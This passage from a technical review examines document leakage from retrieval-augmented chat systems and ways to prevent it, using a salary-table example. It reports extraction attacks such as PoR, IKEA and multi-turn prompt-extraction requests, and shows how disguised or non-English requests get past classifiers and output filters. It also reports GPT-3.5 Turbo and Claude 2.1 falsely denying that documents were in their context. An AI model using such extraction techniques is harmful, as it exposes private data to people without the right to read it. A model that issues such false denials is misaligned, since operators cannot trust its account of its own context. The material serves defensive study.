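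Designers should therefore assume that anyone who can prompt the model while a text is in its context can read that text, even though models do refuse some requests. They should decide who may read a passage before it enters the context, and decide again if new people join the chat.

OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of software risks, now gives nearly the same advice. Its 2025 list for applications built on language models had an entry on leaked system prompts. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by the security company Invicti, the August 2026 edition renamed that entry "Hidden Context Exposure" and widened it to include tool descriptions, retrieved policy text and anything else in the context that the end user isn't meant to see. Invicti quotes the guide's advice to designers that "any contents of the context should not be considered a secret".

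SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, a training company's version of the entry, recommends keeping sensitive data out of hidden context. That is sensible for a password, which the model rarely needs, but doesn't help with a chat meant to answer the manager's questions about salaries. The salaries have to enter that chat's context, and the operator can only control who else can prompt the model while they are there.

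The entry on sensitive information comes closer to this. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports the 2026 definition as a system built on a language model exposing confidential, regulated, privileged or proprietary data through an unauthorised channel. By that definition, a reply that is proper for the manager to receive can be a disclosure if the colleague receives it. The older version, OWASP's *LLM02:2025 Sensitive Information Disclosure*, already warned that a model may not follow restrictions written into its system prompt.

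OWASP ranks sensitive information disclosure second, as it did in 2025. A vote among practitioners counts for three-quarters of the ranking, and a collection of 7,714 recorded incidents, 6,639 of them detailed enough to classify, counts for the rest. Invicti reports that this was the only entry on which the vote and the incident data fully agreed. That is decent evidence that such leaks are a real problem in working systems. But the category also includes data that users typed in by mistake and that later turned up in replies, so the ranking is weak evidence of how often anyone extracts a document by asking.

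OWASP's design advice doesn't depend on that frequency. When OWASP (2026) announced the new resources, Steve Wilson, the list's founder, recommended assuming that AI will sometimes be fooled and putting enforceable controls around what it can access.

### When the user was entitled to an answer

A sceptic might say that much of this crosses no boundary, because the operator provided the documents to answer users' questions and a user who receives the source passage has received a very complete answer.

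The objection is right for a document that the user may read in full, such as an uploaded lease. It is harder to assess when the operator wants users to have answers but not the text, as a publisher might with a paid reference work. That is an ordinary thing to want, and a user who copies out the work has gone beyond what the publisher allowed. But it is difficult to enforce, because enough answers together reproduce the text, or at least everything of value in it. In practice, the publisher can only limit how much each user takes, which may be worth doing even though a patient user can get around the limit.

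An operator can enforce a stricter version by giving the model the answer instead of the document. If employees may know a department's average salary but not individual salaries, the database can calculate the average and pass only that number to the model. No request can then make the model reveal a row of the table, because the context doesn't contain one.

Even this has a gap that predates language models. Suppose the average for five people is £60,000 and, after one person joins, the average for six is £62,000. Anyone who has asked both times can work out the newcomer's salary:

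$$6\times 62{,}000-5\times 60{,}000=72{,}000$$

The company would have to decide whether to publish averages for such a small group, but it would know which numbers it was deciding about. If the whole table were in the context, the company would have to anticipate every question that might reveal part of it.

The objection is partly right, since the mistake often happens before the reply. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* makes a similar argument that the real risk with system prompts lies in storing sensitive data in them or leaving authorisation to the model, rather than in the disclosure itself. If the colleague is not allowed to see the salaries, the application made the mistake when it put them into the context of a model that the colleague could question.

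### The model as the boundary

Another objection is that a model trained to keep secrets could itself be the boundary, just as companies trust human assistants to keep them. An assistant who has read the salary table can discuss the budget with the colleague without mentioning anyone's pay. Recent models have also become much more discreet. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, refused all 350 direct requests for a Social Security number in tests by Fairoze and colleagues.

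A run of 350 refusals is still compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 0.85%. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If *p* is 0.85%, at least one of a hundred attempts would succeed about 57% of the time. The true rate for direct requests may well be zero, and attempts are not fully independent, since a model that refuses a request once will often refuse it again. But an attacker can also ask indirectly, and an indirect request got the number out of the same model in most trials. Testing can show only that a model resists the requests the testers thought of. The database rule is easier to trust because an auditor can read it and see that it doesn't depend on the colleague's wording.

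In its 2025 entry, OWASP said that training a model not to reveal its system prompt can be effective but is no guarantee. It said authorisation must not be left to the model, "through the system prompt or otherwise", because such controls need to be deterministic and auditable. It described language models as not "currently" suited to that, which leaves open the possibility that better models might be.

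Better models would still need information about who is asking and who may read the table. If the application can supply both facts, it can usually decide for itself whether the user may read the table, and leave it out if not.

The model's judgement is more useful when a restriction can't be expressed as a list of readers. A project report may be suitable for the whole company except for one paragraph, on page 30, about a colleague's illness. The file's permissions would let everyone read that paragraph, but a model could recognise it as private. It could do so when the application indexes the report, before anyone has asked a question, and a person could then check the result.

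## Recognising a leak and filtering it

If the salary table is already in the context of a chat that the colleague can use, the operator can still try to stop the model from revealing it, or check each reply before sending it. To know whether either works, the operator needs a way to recognise a leak. Researchers need one too, because the success rates they publish depend on which replies they count as leaks.

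### Overlap tests, judges and planted markers

Suppose again that a chunk reads "Dana Reyes earns 90,000 pounds a year". The model could quote the sentence or paraphrase it as "Reyes is on 90k". It could give a single fact from it, such as that the highest salary is 90,000. Or it could invent a figure and reply "Dana Reyes earns 70,000 pounds a year". Six of the chunk's seven words appear in this reply in the same order, so its ROUGE-L recall is 0.86, while the accurate paraphrase scores 0.14. A test that flags anything above 0.5 would flag the invented salary and miss the paraphrased leak, and raising the threshold to 0.9 would flag neither.

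The threshold matters less when a model copies chunks nearly whole, as o4-mini did under PoR. A stricter test counts only unbroken runs of matching words, and Zhang and colleagues also used a version that ignores runs shorter than 50 tokens. Runs that long rarely match by chance, so a match is good evidence of copying, but the test misses short leaks, such as a seven-word sentence about someone's pay.

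A second language model can also read the reply and judge whether it leaked. In principle, such a judge can recognise a paraphrase. Agarwal and colleagues compared GPT-4 as a judge with their overlap test on the 200 replies they had labelled by hand. Precision is the share of flagged replies that actually leaked, and recall here is the share of leaks that the test caught.

| Test | Precision, first turn | Recall, first turn | Precision, second turn | Recall, second turn |
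|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4 judge | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 1.00 |

The judge was no better. It missed about a fifth of the real leaks on the first turn, and its precision was lower on the second. A newer model might well do better, but an operator would have to check it against human labels in the same way.

The overlap test's precision rose sharply between the turns, though the test had not become better at clearing harmless replies. The paper also gives its balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall and the share of harmless replies that the test clears. This was 0.92 on the first turn and 0.87 on the second. Since recall was 1.00 both times, the test cleared 84% of harmless replies on the first turn and only 74% on the second. Precision rose because there were far more real leaks to find. If *π* is the share of replies that leak, *r* is recall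 and *f* is the share of harmless replies that the test wrongly flags, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}$$

The published figures imply that about 22 of the 100 first-turn replies and 86 of the 100 second-turn replies had leaked. Leaks would be rarer on live traffic, where most users ask ordinary questions, so an operator can't expect a precision of 0.96, or even 0.64. If one reply in 1,000 leaked and the test wrongly flagged 16% of the others, the operator would get about 160 false alarms for each leak. Replies to ordinary questions may set off fewer false alarms than replies to attacks, but the false-alarm rate would have to be very low before anyone could act on every alarm.

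False alarms could also account for most of the 17.7% success rate that the study reported for first messages, since 16% of harmless replies were flagged. The second-turn results are therefore the better guide to whether a defence worked, although this estimate is rough because it rests on about a dozen false alarms in the hand-labelled sample.

An operator can also plant a marker, a made-up string that appears nowhere else, such as the name of a nonexistent employee in a row of the salary table. If that name appears in a reply, the text almost certainly came from the table. Markers should raise few false alarms, but they don't catch leaks that leave out the marked row, and a fake row would distort the average salary.

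Much of the published work on markers aims instead to show that someone else's system is using a particular collection. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Is Not One Event*, surveyed 118 papers on protecting RAG systems and found 18 that mainly measured this kind of detection. They report that one such scheme, by Lv and colleagues, fell from 100% to 46.67% on its own measure of integrity when outside text was added to the database. Even a reliable marker reveals a leak only afterwards, unless the application checks for the marker before sending the reply.

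### Denials and inventions

A model's reply may also deny that its context contains text that is there. In sample replies that Agarwal and colleagues published, GPT-3.5 Turbo's reply stated that its input had not included the documents, and Claude 2.1's stated that it had no memory of previous conversations, although the documents were in both prompts. In the full experiment, these models leaked on 84.6% and 69.9% of second turns, respectively. Their denials were probably stock phrases learned in training, with little connection to what was in the context.

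Asking the model is therefore a poor way to find out whether the salary table is still in the team's thread. The operator should log the context that the application assembles and search that instead. If old turns are kept as an encrypted summary, the operator can't search them. Questioning the model can then show that the table is still there, if a reply quotes it, but a denial is very weak evidence that it is gone.

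Invented documents cause the opposite problem. Agarwal et al. counted them as no leak, along with refusals and ordinary answers, which makes sense if the only concern is secrecy. But the colleague may believe a false salary for Dana Reyes and repeat it. An overlap score won't show that the salary is invented, so someone with access to the table has to check the reply against it.

### Secrecy instructions and other changes to the prompt

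The simplest defence is a sentence in the system prompt telling the model to keep its documents private. Agarwal and colleagues tested this and six other defences that don't require access to a model's weights, using the same two-message attack as before. Without defences, the attack succeeded on 17.1% of first turns and 82.2% of second turns for the seven closed (commercial) models, and on 18.9% and 92.7% for the three open ones. The table gives the change from these rates in percentage points, so a minus sign means less leakage.

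| Defence | Closed, first turn | Closed, second turn | Open, first turn | Open, second turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two worked examples | +1.6 | −8.6 | +17.6 | −10.2 |
| Secrecy instruction | −5.6 | −50.2 | −0.4 | +4.6 |
| User's message in a separate turn | −5.2 | −7.5 | −4.4 | −7.4 |
| User's message between two blocks of instructions | −9.5 | −6.0 | −9.1 | +2.8 |
| XML tags around each part of the prompt | +5.5 | +3.4 | +2.1 | +4.8 |
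| The five above together | −13.6 | −52.0 | −14.6 | +1.0 |
| Replies in a fixed data format | −13.0 | −14.4 | −11.6 | −28.2 |
| Query rewriting | −16.8 | −32.4 | −17.6 | −7.9 |
| All seven together | −17.0 | −76.9 | −15.1 | −32.9 |

On average, the secrecy instruction reduced second-turn leaks from the closed models more than any other single defence, but the average is a poor guide to its effect on a given model. GPT-4's leak rate fell from 99.9% to 3.5%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 84.6% to 0.5%. The rates for Gemini Pro and the two Cohere models fell by less than 8 points each, and all three open models leaked slightly more with the instruction than without it.

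XML tags are labels in angle brackets that mark where each part of a prompt begins and ends. They were meant to help the model separate the operator's instructions from the user's message, but they raised leakage in all four columns. Claude 2.1's second-turn rate rose from 69.9% to 92.5%. The researchers call the result surprising and don't explain it. Clear labels may make it easier for a model to find the text the attacker wants, but the study didn't test this. The worked examples also raised leakage on first turns, partly because the study counted the examples themselves as protected text, so adding them gave the models more to leak.

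On the closed models, the first five defences together did barely better on second turns than the secrecy instruction alone, though they added 383 tokens to each query and the instruction added only 43.

On second turns, requiring replies in a fixed data format helped the open models more than the closed ones, and it raised leakage on Claude 2.1 by 17.1 points. A format limits the kinds of reply a model can give, but a text field can still hold a copied document.

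With all seven defences, the attack succeeded on 5.3% of second turns for closed models and 59.8% for open ones, although averaging the published figures for each model gives 4.6% and 56.0%. The attack succeeded 0% of the time against GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, and between 9% and 10% of the time against Gemini Pro and the Cohere models.

The gap between closed and open models may be less general than it looks. The same defences cut the second-turn rate of Phi-3-mini, a small model with open weights, from 95.5% to 0.2%. The difference probably depends on how well a model follows the operator's instructions when a user pushes back, rather than on whether its weights are open.

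The researchers also fine-tuned Phi-3-mini on more than 1,300 examples to refuse extraction requests. Without the other defences, this made no useful difference, and the second-turn rate was slightly higher, at 97.2%. They suggest that the training set was too small or that the attack looked too harmless to recognise.

Like the undefended results, these are limited to a single script and obsolete models, and the attacker didn't change approach when a defence worked. The overlap test also counted only near-complete copies, so a defence that led a model to paraphrase a document would look like a success. The paper reports how many tokens the defences use but gives no scores for answer quality.

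*Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* tested a secrecy instruction, which told the model not to reveal raw or private text, against six attacks using newer models. The instruction reduced copying by every attack that contained an explicit request to copy, but it had much less effect on IKEA, which sends ordinary-looking questions. A model that answers a normal question in its own words may appear to be complying with the instruction.

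### Rewriting or blocking the request

A query rewriter can work as a defence because the model receives the rewritten question instead of the user's own words. Agarwal and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo as the rewriter and told it to keep each question within the chat's subject. The attack's first message contained a real question and a request to print the prompt. The rewriter usually kept the question and dropped the request, which brought first-turn leakage close to zero.

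The second message contained no question to keep, so rewriting it tended to produce a tidier version of the request, and closed models still leaked about half the time. In the team's thread, the table is already in the history, so the colleague's request would be of this second kind. Rewriting added only 58 tokens to each query, but it needed another model call, which slows every reply.

An input classifier reads the message and decides whether it is trying to extract text. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, which labelled each message safe, unsafe or unknown. The application passed on safe messages and cut the suspicious part out of unsafe ones. For unknown messages, it applied fixed rules to remove common phrases that try to override instructions. They also tested two ready-made filters from Meta, Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3. The figures are cumulative leakage, with DeepSeek-V3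 answering from the financial collection:

| Attack | No defence | GPT-4.1 mini classifier | Prompt Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction from Qi and colleagues | 57.5% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 56.8% |
| PoR | 48.7% | 0.2% | 12.4% | 48.7% |
| RAG-Thief | 30.3% | 2.0% | 1.2% | 30.8% |
| IKEA | 13.6% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 13.5% |
| DGEA | 7.5% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 7.5% |
| TGTB | 7.3% | 0.6% | 2.4% | 7.3% |

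The classifier cut five of the six attacks below 1%. Llama Guard had almost no effect, presumably because it is built to moderate harmful content, and a request to repeat financial documents isn't harmful in that sense. An operator who installs a general safety filter may therefore have no protection against extraction.

Disguising the requests restored much of the leakage. The original attacks all asked for a copy in fairly obvious terms, so the table mainly shows that a model can recognise an obvious request.

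IKEA's figure of 0.3% is particularly easy to misread because Zhang and colleagues had added a copying instruction to IKEA, which the classifier could detect. The benchmark tested the original IKEA against a similar classifier, which stopped most of the other attacks but was ineffective against IKEA. The colleague who asks what Dana Reyes earns would also get past that classifier.

Classifiers can also fail in languages other than English. Liu and colleagues cite work by Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) in which an input judge blocked extraction requests in English but left a leak rate of 7.5% in Arabic and 17.5% in Swahili.

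A filter can also raise false alarms. Zhang and colleagues told their classifier to treat requests to repeat content or return a whole document as signs of theft, so a tenant who asks for the exact wording of the repairs clause in their own lease might set it off. Their results show how many attacks got through but not how many legitimate requests were wrongly flagged, so an operator would have to measure that before relying on the classifier.

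### Similarity thresholds

With a similarity threshold, the retriever drops any chunk whose score is too low, so a query that has little to do with the collection retrieves nothing and the model has nothing to copy. This works well against attacks that send odd queries to reach as much of a collection as possible. In the benchmark, a threshold reduced DGEA's retrieval score from 60.9% to 24.0%. The score of CopyBreak, which builds queries around passages it has already extracted, fell only from 26.5% to 22.4%.

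IKEA's score rose from 24.5% to 31.3%. The score is the share of retrieved chunks that are new, so it can rise even when the attacker reaches less text. For example, if an attack retrieves 100 chunks and 25 are new, it scores 25%. If the threshold then removes 30 chunks, three of them new, the attacker has only 22 new chunks, but the score rises to 31%.

The benchmark calls this the strongest of its four defences, with some justification, since a threshold of 0.5 or more brought nearly every attack close to zero. However, raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 greatly reduced recall, the share of relevant documents the retriever found for ordinary questions. Liu and colleagues cite a similar defence by Zeng and colleagues (2024) that cut copying but lowered the answers' ROUGE-L score from 0.39 to 0.13.

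A threshold also means little without details of the rest of the system. Zhang and colleagues' retriever already dropped anything below 0.75, and PoR still obtained most of the Enron email chunks that 200 queries could reach. Systems also use different embedding models, whose scores aren't on a common scale.

The threshold protects the salary table least. The table is likely to be the closest match in the collection to the colleague's question about pay, so any threshold low enough for the manager to get an answer would also let the colleague's question through.

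### Summarising the chunks

An operator can also shorten the retrieved text so that there is less to copy. The summariser that Zhang and colleagues tested was a separate model, which passed on only the parts of each chunk relevant to the question. These averages across six models come from their published figures for leakage and faithfulness to the retrieved text, comparing a pipeline with and without the summariser:

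| Collection | Leakage without | Leakage with | Faithfulness without | Faithfulness with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific | 6.4% | 0.6% | 64 | 35 |
| Medical | 11.4% | 7.7% | 56 | 52 |
| Financial | 17.6% | 6.8% | 71 | 61 |

The summariser produced the largest relative drop in leakage on the scientific collection, but faithfulness there fell by nearly half. On the medical collection, leakage and faithfulness both fell only slightly, and two of the six models, Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, leaked more text with the summariser than without it. The average loss of faithfulness is therefore a poor guide to what a particular company would see.

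The summariser was told to copy relevant passages exactly where possible and to keep every number, date and percentage, so it can't protect a figure that the question asks for. If the colleague asked what Dana Reyes earns, the summariser would remove the rest of the table and pass on her salary. Summarising limits what a request for the whole table reveals, but it helps the colleague who wants one figure.

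A simpler version leaves the chunks unchanged and tells the main model to summarise them in its reply. The full text is still in the context, so the defence depends on the model following that instruction. In the benchmark, this lowered the similarity between replies and retrieved text for all six attacks. Queries unrelated to the retrieved text often produced an empty summary, which also lowered the attacks' success rate.

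Liu and colleagues tested a similar instruction on 80 questions, but measured only whether a reply contained the exact answer to a question about the source. They compared replies with and without the document in the context, to separate answers drawn from the document from those the model could give without it. The instruction changed the result by −0.4 percentage points on Qwen3-8B, with a 95% interval from −8.3 to 7.5, and by 0.0 points on Phi-4-14B. This rules out a large effect on that measure, though the measure detected only 51.8% of the cases that human readers counted as recovery. The two results are compatible because a summary can differ greatly from the original wording and still contain the requested fact.

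The same experiment shows how hard it is to measure a defence's effect on answer quality. The summary instruction appeared to lower quality by 4.0 to 7.9 points on token F1, which scores the words an answer shares with a short reference answer. But token F1 penalises long replies. Qwen3-8B scored 18.9 when it answered freely and 46.8 when told to be brief, so some of the apparent drop may come from longer replies that were just as correct.

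### Checking the reply

An output filter compares the finished reply with the chunks that went into the prompt. This check doesn't depend on inferring the user's intent, so making a request look innocent doesn't directly defeat it. Zhang and colleagues' filter replaced a reply with a warning if its ROUGE-L F1 score against the retrieved text exceeded 0.5. Together with the input classifier, it kept leakage from the original attacks at or below 0.1% on three of the four collections. On the medical collection, leakage from some attacks was still as high as 10.0%.

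The output filter removed only part of the leakage from the disguised requests. Leakage ranged from 11.3% to 59.6% with the input classifier alone, and from 3.2% to 30.0% with the output filter added.

One likely reason is that F1 falls when a reply contains text besides the copy. Suppose a 400-word reply includes a whole 100-word chunk. Its recall is 1, its precision is 0.25, and its F1 is 0.4, so the filter lets it through. Zhang and colleagues measured leaks by recall for this reason, but their filter used F1. A filter based on recall would catch that reply, though it would also block more legitimate answers that quote a short source in full.

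Other defences act while the model is writing. Liu and colleagues describe one by Yao and colleagues (2026) that backs up and tries different words whenever a reply starts to match a protected name or detail. The context leakage rate with this defence was still 24.3%. Another, by Wang and colleagues (2026), adds random noise to the model's choice of words to give a mathematical limit on disclosure, but at its strictest settings the text became very poor by the paper's own measure. An operator can also remove names before indexing, but this reduced retrieval recall by up to 35% in work by Zhu and colleagues (2026).

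### Copied words and recovered facts

Liu and colleagues sorted the 118 papers in their survey by what each one mainly measured, because papers on protecting RAG systems may test quite different things. Only 21 of them, or 17.8%, mainly measured disclosure or reconstruction of content. Of those, 14 scored the text that a user receives, and seven scored attempts to rebuild documents by other means, such as from stored vectors. The largest group, 47 papers, tested whether the system resisted tampering or credited its sources correctly, but a system could do perfectly on those tests and still quote private files to anyone who asked.

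Few of the papers tested a persistent attacker. In 51 papers, the attacker could send only one query, and 11 allowed several queries, each adapted to earlier replies. Only 16 considered an attacker who was authorised to use the system, as a paying subscriber copying out a reference work would be. Yet 108 of the 118 papers reported that their defence improved protection. Since researchers nearly always tested their own defences, this is weak evidence that a defence would withstand someone who wanted to break it.

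The papers that scored replies reported more problems. Judging from the survey's percentages, 10 of the 14 found a clear improvement, and in five an adaptive attacker recovered protected content. The numbers are small, but they suggest that defences look less successful when researchers measure what reaches the user.

Liu and colleagues then ran their own test on 192 documents from Wikipedia and scientific papers, with three questions about hidden facts for each document. Without a defence, the models copied runs of 20 tokens in 64.1% to 89.1% of cases where the rules forbade quotation. An output filter that removed any run of eight words matching a protected source, and left the rest of the reply in place, reduced copying to 0.0%.

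They then gave an automated attacker three queries and let it adapt each one to what the earlier replies had revealed, refused or blacked out. With the filter on, the attacker recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from Qwen3-8B (95% interval 36.7% to 60.8%) and 31.7% from a smaller Qwen model. After one query, it had recovered only 3.3% from Qwen3-8B, so a single-query test would have made the filter look almost perfect.

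Some of these facts may have come from the models' training, since part of the collection was from Wikipedia. The models were also small, so the exact percentages probably won't carry over to a larger commercial model. But human readers who didn't know which replies came from the filtered system found a similar pattern on Phi-4-14B, judging that 66.7% of replies gave away substantial content without the filter and 38.9% did with it.

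The filter failed on facts because it searched for wording, and a fact can be much shorter than eight words, as in "Her salary is 90,000". An operator could make the filter trigger on shorter runs of words, but a filter strict enough to catch that reply would also remove ordinary phrases from many harmless replies. For the salary table, searching replies for the actual salaries would be more practical. That would catch the figure 90,000, but not a reply that she earns twice as much as the colleague.

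## Controlling which documents enter the prompt

An output filter has to recognise every form in which a salary might appear in a reply. The operator can instead keep the salary table out of the colleague's context, so that no request can extract it. The blog post *Authorization Before Retrieval* (2026) describes this as authorisation shaping the search, so that the model never sees data it isn't allowed to use. Checking permissions only during the search is not enough, because text also enters the context from earlier turns and from memory.

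### Filtering a search by the asker's rights

Access control starts during indexing. When the program reads the salary table from the company folder, it also reads the list of the three people who may open it and copies that list onto each of the table's fourteen chunks. If the list names a group, such as "directors", the program should store the group's name instead of its members' names, so that someone who leaves the group loses access without anyone re-indexing the file.

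When the colleague asks a question, the application sends it with the colleague's identity, which it takes from the login, not from anything the colleague types. The prompt builder receives only chunks that the colleague may read. *RAG Authorization*, documentation for the permission-checking system OpenFGA, describes one way to do this, called post-filtering, in which the application searches first and then checks each document it found in a single batch request. The application can also ask OpenFGA for a list of every document the colleague may read and keep only the search results on that list.

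The order of these steps affects what the colleague receives. If the retriever returns ten results, a question about pay may bring back ten chunks of the salary table. Post-filtering removes all ten and leaves the model with no documents, even if the staff handbook's page on pay bands ranked eleventh. If the filter ran before the ranking, the retriever would have returned the handbook page.

In *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality*, Nouyep, Puys and Salva (2026) tested document filtering on 3,600 medical documents under nine access policies. With no filter, every query returned at least one forbidden document, and about 86% of the returned chunks were forbidden. Removing forbidden documents before ranking raised recall of permitted material in the top ten results from 0.28 to 0.44.

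Late filtering also exposes forbidden text to more parts of the system. Liu and colleagues cite work by Namboothiri (2026) in which fetching first and checking afterwards exposed unauthorised context in 86.1% of queries. Exposed text doesn't always reach the model, since OpenFGA's sequence removes it before the prompt. But anything between the search and the check, such as a reranking model or a log, may receive it.

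The same survey reports that Budigi and Sirigiri (2026) moved the check into the database, and leakage between customers fell from 0.2% to zero across 1,000 queries. If the first figure also comes from 1,000 queries, it represents only two leaks, and a system still leaking at that rate would show none in 1,000 queries about one time in seven.

Some retrievers also follow links from one chunk to related ones. A project report the colleague can access could link to a contract they aren't allowed to see, so checking permissions only for the report could expose the contract. Xu and colleagues describe a defence called Retrieval Pivot that checks permissions again at each link.

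### One index or several

An operator can also build a separate index for each group and send a user's question only to the indexes that user may search. The company in the example would need one index for the handbook, one for the salary table and one for the draft contract that the manager shares with two lawyers. If a developer then forgets a filter, the colleague still can't retrieve the salary table, because the colleague's question goes only to the handbook's index.

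Separate indexes also remove a subtler influence. When a search ranks documents partly by how rare their words are, forbidden documents in the same index can change the order of the permitted ones. Liu (2026), in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, notes that preventing this requires separate index statistics for each audience. (This Liu is an independent researcher and not one of the survey's authors.)

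Separate indexes are harder to manage when groups share documents. A document for both directors and lawyers needs either an index for that combination of groups or a copy in each group's index, in which case the operator must remember to delete both copies. Ten groups can form 1,023 combinations, although a real company would use far fewer. The application also has to send the manager's questions to all three indexes and merge the results.

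One filtered index handles overlapping permissions more easily, since changing who can read a document means editing a label. But fast vector searches examine only part of an index, and Chronis and colleagues (2025), whom Liu cites, found that filters violate the assumptions behind this shortcut. A filtered search may then miss chunks the user is allowed to read.

Separate indexes therefore suit a few groups whose documents should never mix, such as competing customers of one software supplier, and filtering suits the departments within each customer. Customers don't necessarily need separate models. *Securing the Agent* (Arceo and Narsing, 2026) describes a design in which customers share one model while a server checks policies when it loads documents and again when it retrieves them.

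### Outdated, missing and guessed permissions

A copied list of readers can go out of date, as Copilot's index did. If the index updates hourly, a director who loses access may keep receiving chunks of the table for up to an hour. Checking current permissions for every chunk in a large index would be slow. It is faster to filter the index by the copied labels and then check the ten remaining results against current permissions, which stops the director from receiving the chunks. A newly admitted reader still has to wait for the next update, which is inconvenient but doesn't leak anything.

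Labels can also be lost, for example when a developer re-cuts the files into chunks and forgets to copy the lists. The application then needs a rule for unlabelled chunks. Liu and colleagues tested the permissive rule, which treats them as open to everyone. With 12.5% of labels missing, verbatim copying returned at rates of 9.4% to 12.5%. Withholding unlabelled chunks from everyone is safer, but users then lose legitimate answers, so the operator should count these chunks and restore their labels.

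A wrong label is harder to find than a missing one because it looks like a correct label. The survey reports that defences for retrieval through linked documents remained vulnerable when researchers randomly corrupted 5% to 10% of the labels. A rule for missing labels won't catch wrong ones, but an operator can compare a sample of labels with the original folders.

Some systems ask a language model to work out what a user may see. *ARBITER* (2025), by Lorenzo and colleagues, did this with 85% accuracy and an F1 score of 0.89. Liu and colleagues report that the test had 389 queries and that a simple static filter did better, with an F1 of 0.93 to 0.94. An accuracy of 85% on 389 queries implies about 58 wrong decisions. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) tested models that write database queries under role-based rules. The models with fewer leaks often refused legitimate requests too.

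A model's guess also depends on the question's wording, which the attacker controls. In work by Byun and colleagues (2025), also from the survey, a confidentiality filter's recall fell to 74.35% when questions left out the project's name. A company that already has a list of permitted readers doesn't need a model to guess, but a model may be useful for proposing labels for old files that have none, if a person checks them.

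The survey found 26 papers that mainly tested whether a system withheld restricted documents or answers. Its percentages imply that 25 reported a clear improvement and only one documented an adaptive attacker recovering protected content. But claims of zero leakage almost always relied on fragile assumptions, such as perfectly clean labels.

### Building permissions into the embeddings

A newer approach changes the vectors so that a question matches only documents under the right policy. It is meant for companies that keep their vectors with a provider they don't fully trust. A server the company does trust holds a secret key for each policy and uses it to transform both the chunks' vectors, before storing them, and an authorised user's question in the same way.

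One method rotates the vectors differently for each policy, so texts with similar meanings no longer have similar vectors unless they share a key. Another adds an anchor, a block of extra coordinates that is identical for every document under one policy and at right angles to the anchors of other policies. If *e_q* and *e* are the vectors of a question and a document, each of length 1, *R_p* is the rotation for policy *p*, and *M* is the anchor's weight, then their similarity before rescaling is

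$$\text{same policy: } \langle e_q,e\rangle+M^2\qquad\text{different policies: } \langle R_pe_q,\,R_{p'}e\rangle$$

The first value is at least *M*² − 1 and the second is at most 1. So if *M*² is greater than 2, every document under the user's policy ranks above every document under another policy, whatever the question is about.

In the medical test, every transformation Nouyep and colleagues tried reduced forbidden results to zero. Recall rose to 0.44, the same as with an ordinary filter before ranking. This is good evidence of separation in normal use, though it comes from one collection with 400 documents per policy and ten results per query.

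Ranking forbidden documents last does not exclude them, so a search could still return them if it asks for more results than the policy has chunks. For example, if a policy covered only the salary table's 14 chunks and the search returned 50 results, the other 36 could come from other policies' documents. A minimum similarity score should remove these, but the experiment did not test such a case.

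The method is much weaker against someone who obtains the vectors. Nouyep and colleagues gave an attacker pairs of original and transformed vectors from a policy the attacker had no right to use. Getting such pairs in practice would require help from the database provider. With 200 to 400 pairs, the attacker could undo a transformation well enough to reproduce 80% of the original top ten search results. To forge a question that the database would match to that policy's documents, the attacker needed 200 to 300 pairs for the anchor method and 500 to 1,800 for the others. Combining two methods did not help much.

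The provider could sort the vectors by policy without any pairs, since a standard clustering method did this almost perfectly. The separation that protects the documents therefore also reveals which ones share a policy.

Testing separation alone can mislead. The anchor method's published code used an anchor so large that rounding erased the differences between documents in a database based on cosine similarity. Separation still held, but recall fell to 0.02.

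The colleague can't carry out these attacks by typing into the chat, because the server chooses the key and never releases the vectors. But the server still has to identify the colleague and look up which policies apply, as it would for an ordinary filter. Changing the vectors seems worthwhile only if the database provider is a concern. Nouyep et al. suggest that cryptographic search may be preferable when the vectors themselves must stay secret.

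### History, uploads and summaries

Even a perfect filter on the index does not affect text already in a session. The simplest protection is to give each user a separate history and memory store, tied to the login. The server should also check that anyone who sends a conversation's ID is a member of that conversation. Separate stores would have defeated MEXTRA, but they also prevent useful sharing. For example, someone who learned a fact in a group chat could not ask about it later in a private one.

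*Authorization Before Context* (Liu, 2026) keeps a shared store and labels each item with the people who were present when the application recorded it. An item enters the context only if everyone now present is on its label. If the application can't tell who is present, it supplies only public items. Bob can therefore use a fact from a group chat he was in when he chats privately with the assistant, but not a fact that Alice told the assistant in private.

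When a turn uses a file, the application should label the turn with only the people who were present and are also on the file's list of readers. If the colleague was already in the thread when the manager loaded the salary table, a label based on presence alone would include the colleague, who has no right to the file.

The application has to check these labels before every call to the model, which in Liu's later paper includes automatic retries. Revoking a person's access therefore takes effect from the next call, but nothing can withdraw text from a call already under way. When somebody joins, the application should build a fresh context from permitted items. If the model's provider stores the conversation, this means starting a new one, because the old one still contains the earlier text.

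Summaries need labels too. In Liu's later design, the application either writes a separate summary for each audience or limits a combined summary to people who may read all its sources. It also records each summary's sources, so if the manager withdraws the salary table, the application stops using every summary that drew on it, including summaries of summaries. It can then write new ones from the remaining sources. If the provider returns encrypted summaries, the operator can't remove the salaries from a summary and would have to discard all of it.

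An expiry date limits how long a mistake can last. The manager may need the table for one afternoon, and the application can delete it that evening along with the replies that used it. A fixed expiry time is safer than waiting for a period of inactivity, because a busy thread may never go quiet for long enough. Deletion may also be incomplete. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, Chakraborttii and colleagues (2026) found that vectors marked as deleted could be turned back into text until the operator rebuilt the index. That risk comes from people with access to the database, not from chat users.

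The evidence for audience labels is mostly synthetic. Liu's first paper reports no forbidden facts in the contexts of 79 test scenarios, and acknowledges that this follows from how the rule is constructed. The later paper used 10,000 simulated conversation histories and found no forbidden items in 200,000 contexts, while an unrestricted search put them in 82% of its contexts. The absence of forbidden items mainly confirms that the program applied its rule correctly.

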